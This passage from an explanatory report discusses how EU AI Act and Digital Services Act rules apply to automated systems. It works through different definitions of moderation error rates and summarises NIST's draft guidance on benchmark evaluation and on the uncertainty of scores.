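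Few of the systems in this section would clearly fall under Article 15. Annex III lists tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not tools that do the same research for law firms. A program that writes clinical notes could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The shop's assistant would normally be in neither group. Buyers of these systems can still ask for the same information in a contract.

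### Error rates in platforms' reports

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online intermediaries such as social networks. Its Article 15, which is separate from Article 15 of the AI Act, requires their transparency reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language.

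"Error rate" can mean several things here. Suppose a platform carries 20 million posts, of which 140,000 break its rules. Its automated system removes 100,000 posts, 15,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal against 10,000 removals, and the platform reverses 4,000.

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removals reversed on appeal | 4,000 / 100,000 | 4% |
| Successful appeals | 4,000 / 10,000 | 40% |
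| Wrong removals among all removals | 15,000 / 100,000 | 15% |
| Acceptable posts removed | 15,000 / 19,860,000 | 0.08% |
| Harmful posts missed | 55,000 / 140,000 | 39% |

A platform can calculate the first two figures from its own records. The 4% measures how often the platform admitted a mistake after a complaint. It excludes the 11,000 wrong removals that nobody successfully appealed, and it would fall if the platform made appeals harder. To calculate the third figure, which equals one minus precision, reviewers have to check a random sample of removed posts. None of these three figures measures how much harmful content stayed online. To measure that, reviewers also have to label posts that the system left alone.

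The breakdown by language can show problems that are not visible in an overall rate, as in the earlier example of a regional dialect. But readers can compare two languages fairly only if their speakers are equally likely to appeal, or if the platform checks random samples in both.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide for testing language models, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until March 31, 2026. The guide aims to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary, so a company can ignore them without breaking a rule.

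A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, deals with the uncertainty of the scores. It focuses on "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy on a wider set of similar questions, not only those in the test. Suppose a model answers 200 questions ten times each, and gets 160 right every time and 40 wrong every time. Its accuracy on those questions is 80%, and repeating the test would not change it. But another 200 questions of the same kind might be easier or harder. If the 200 are a random sample, the margin of error for the wider set is about 5.5 points. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would understate that margin as 1.8 points.

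NIST's method is a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that can estimate both how difficult each question is and how well each language model performs. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But evaluators can't calculate from mock consultations how a note-taking system will perform in a noisy clinic with patients who interrupt.
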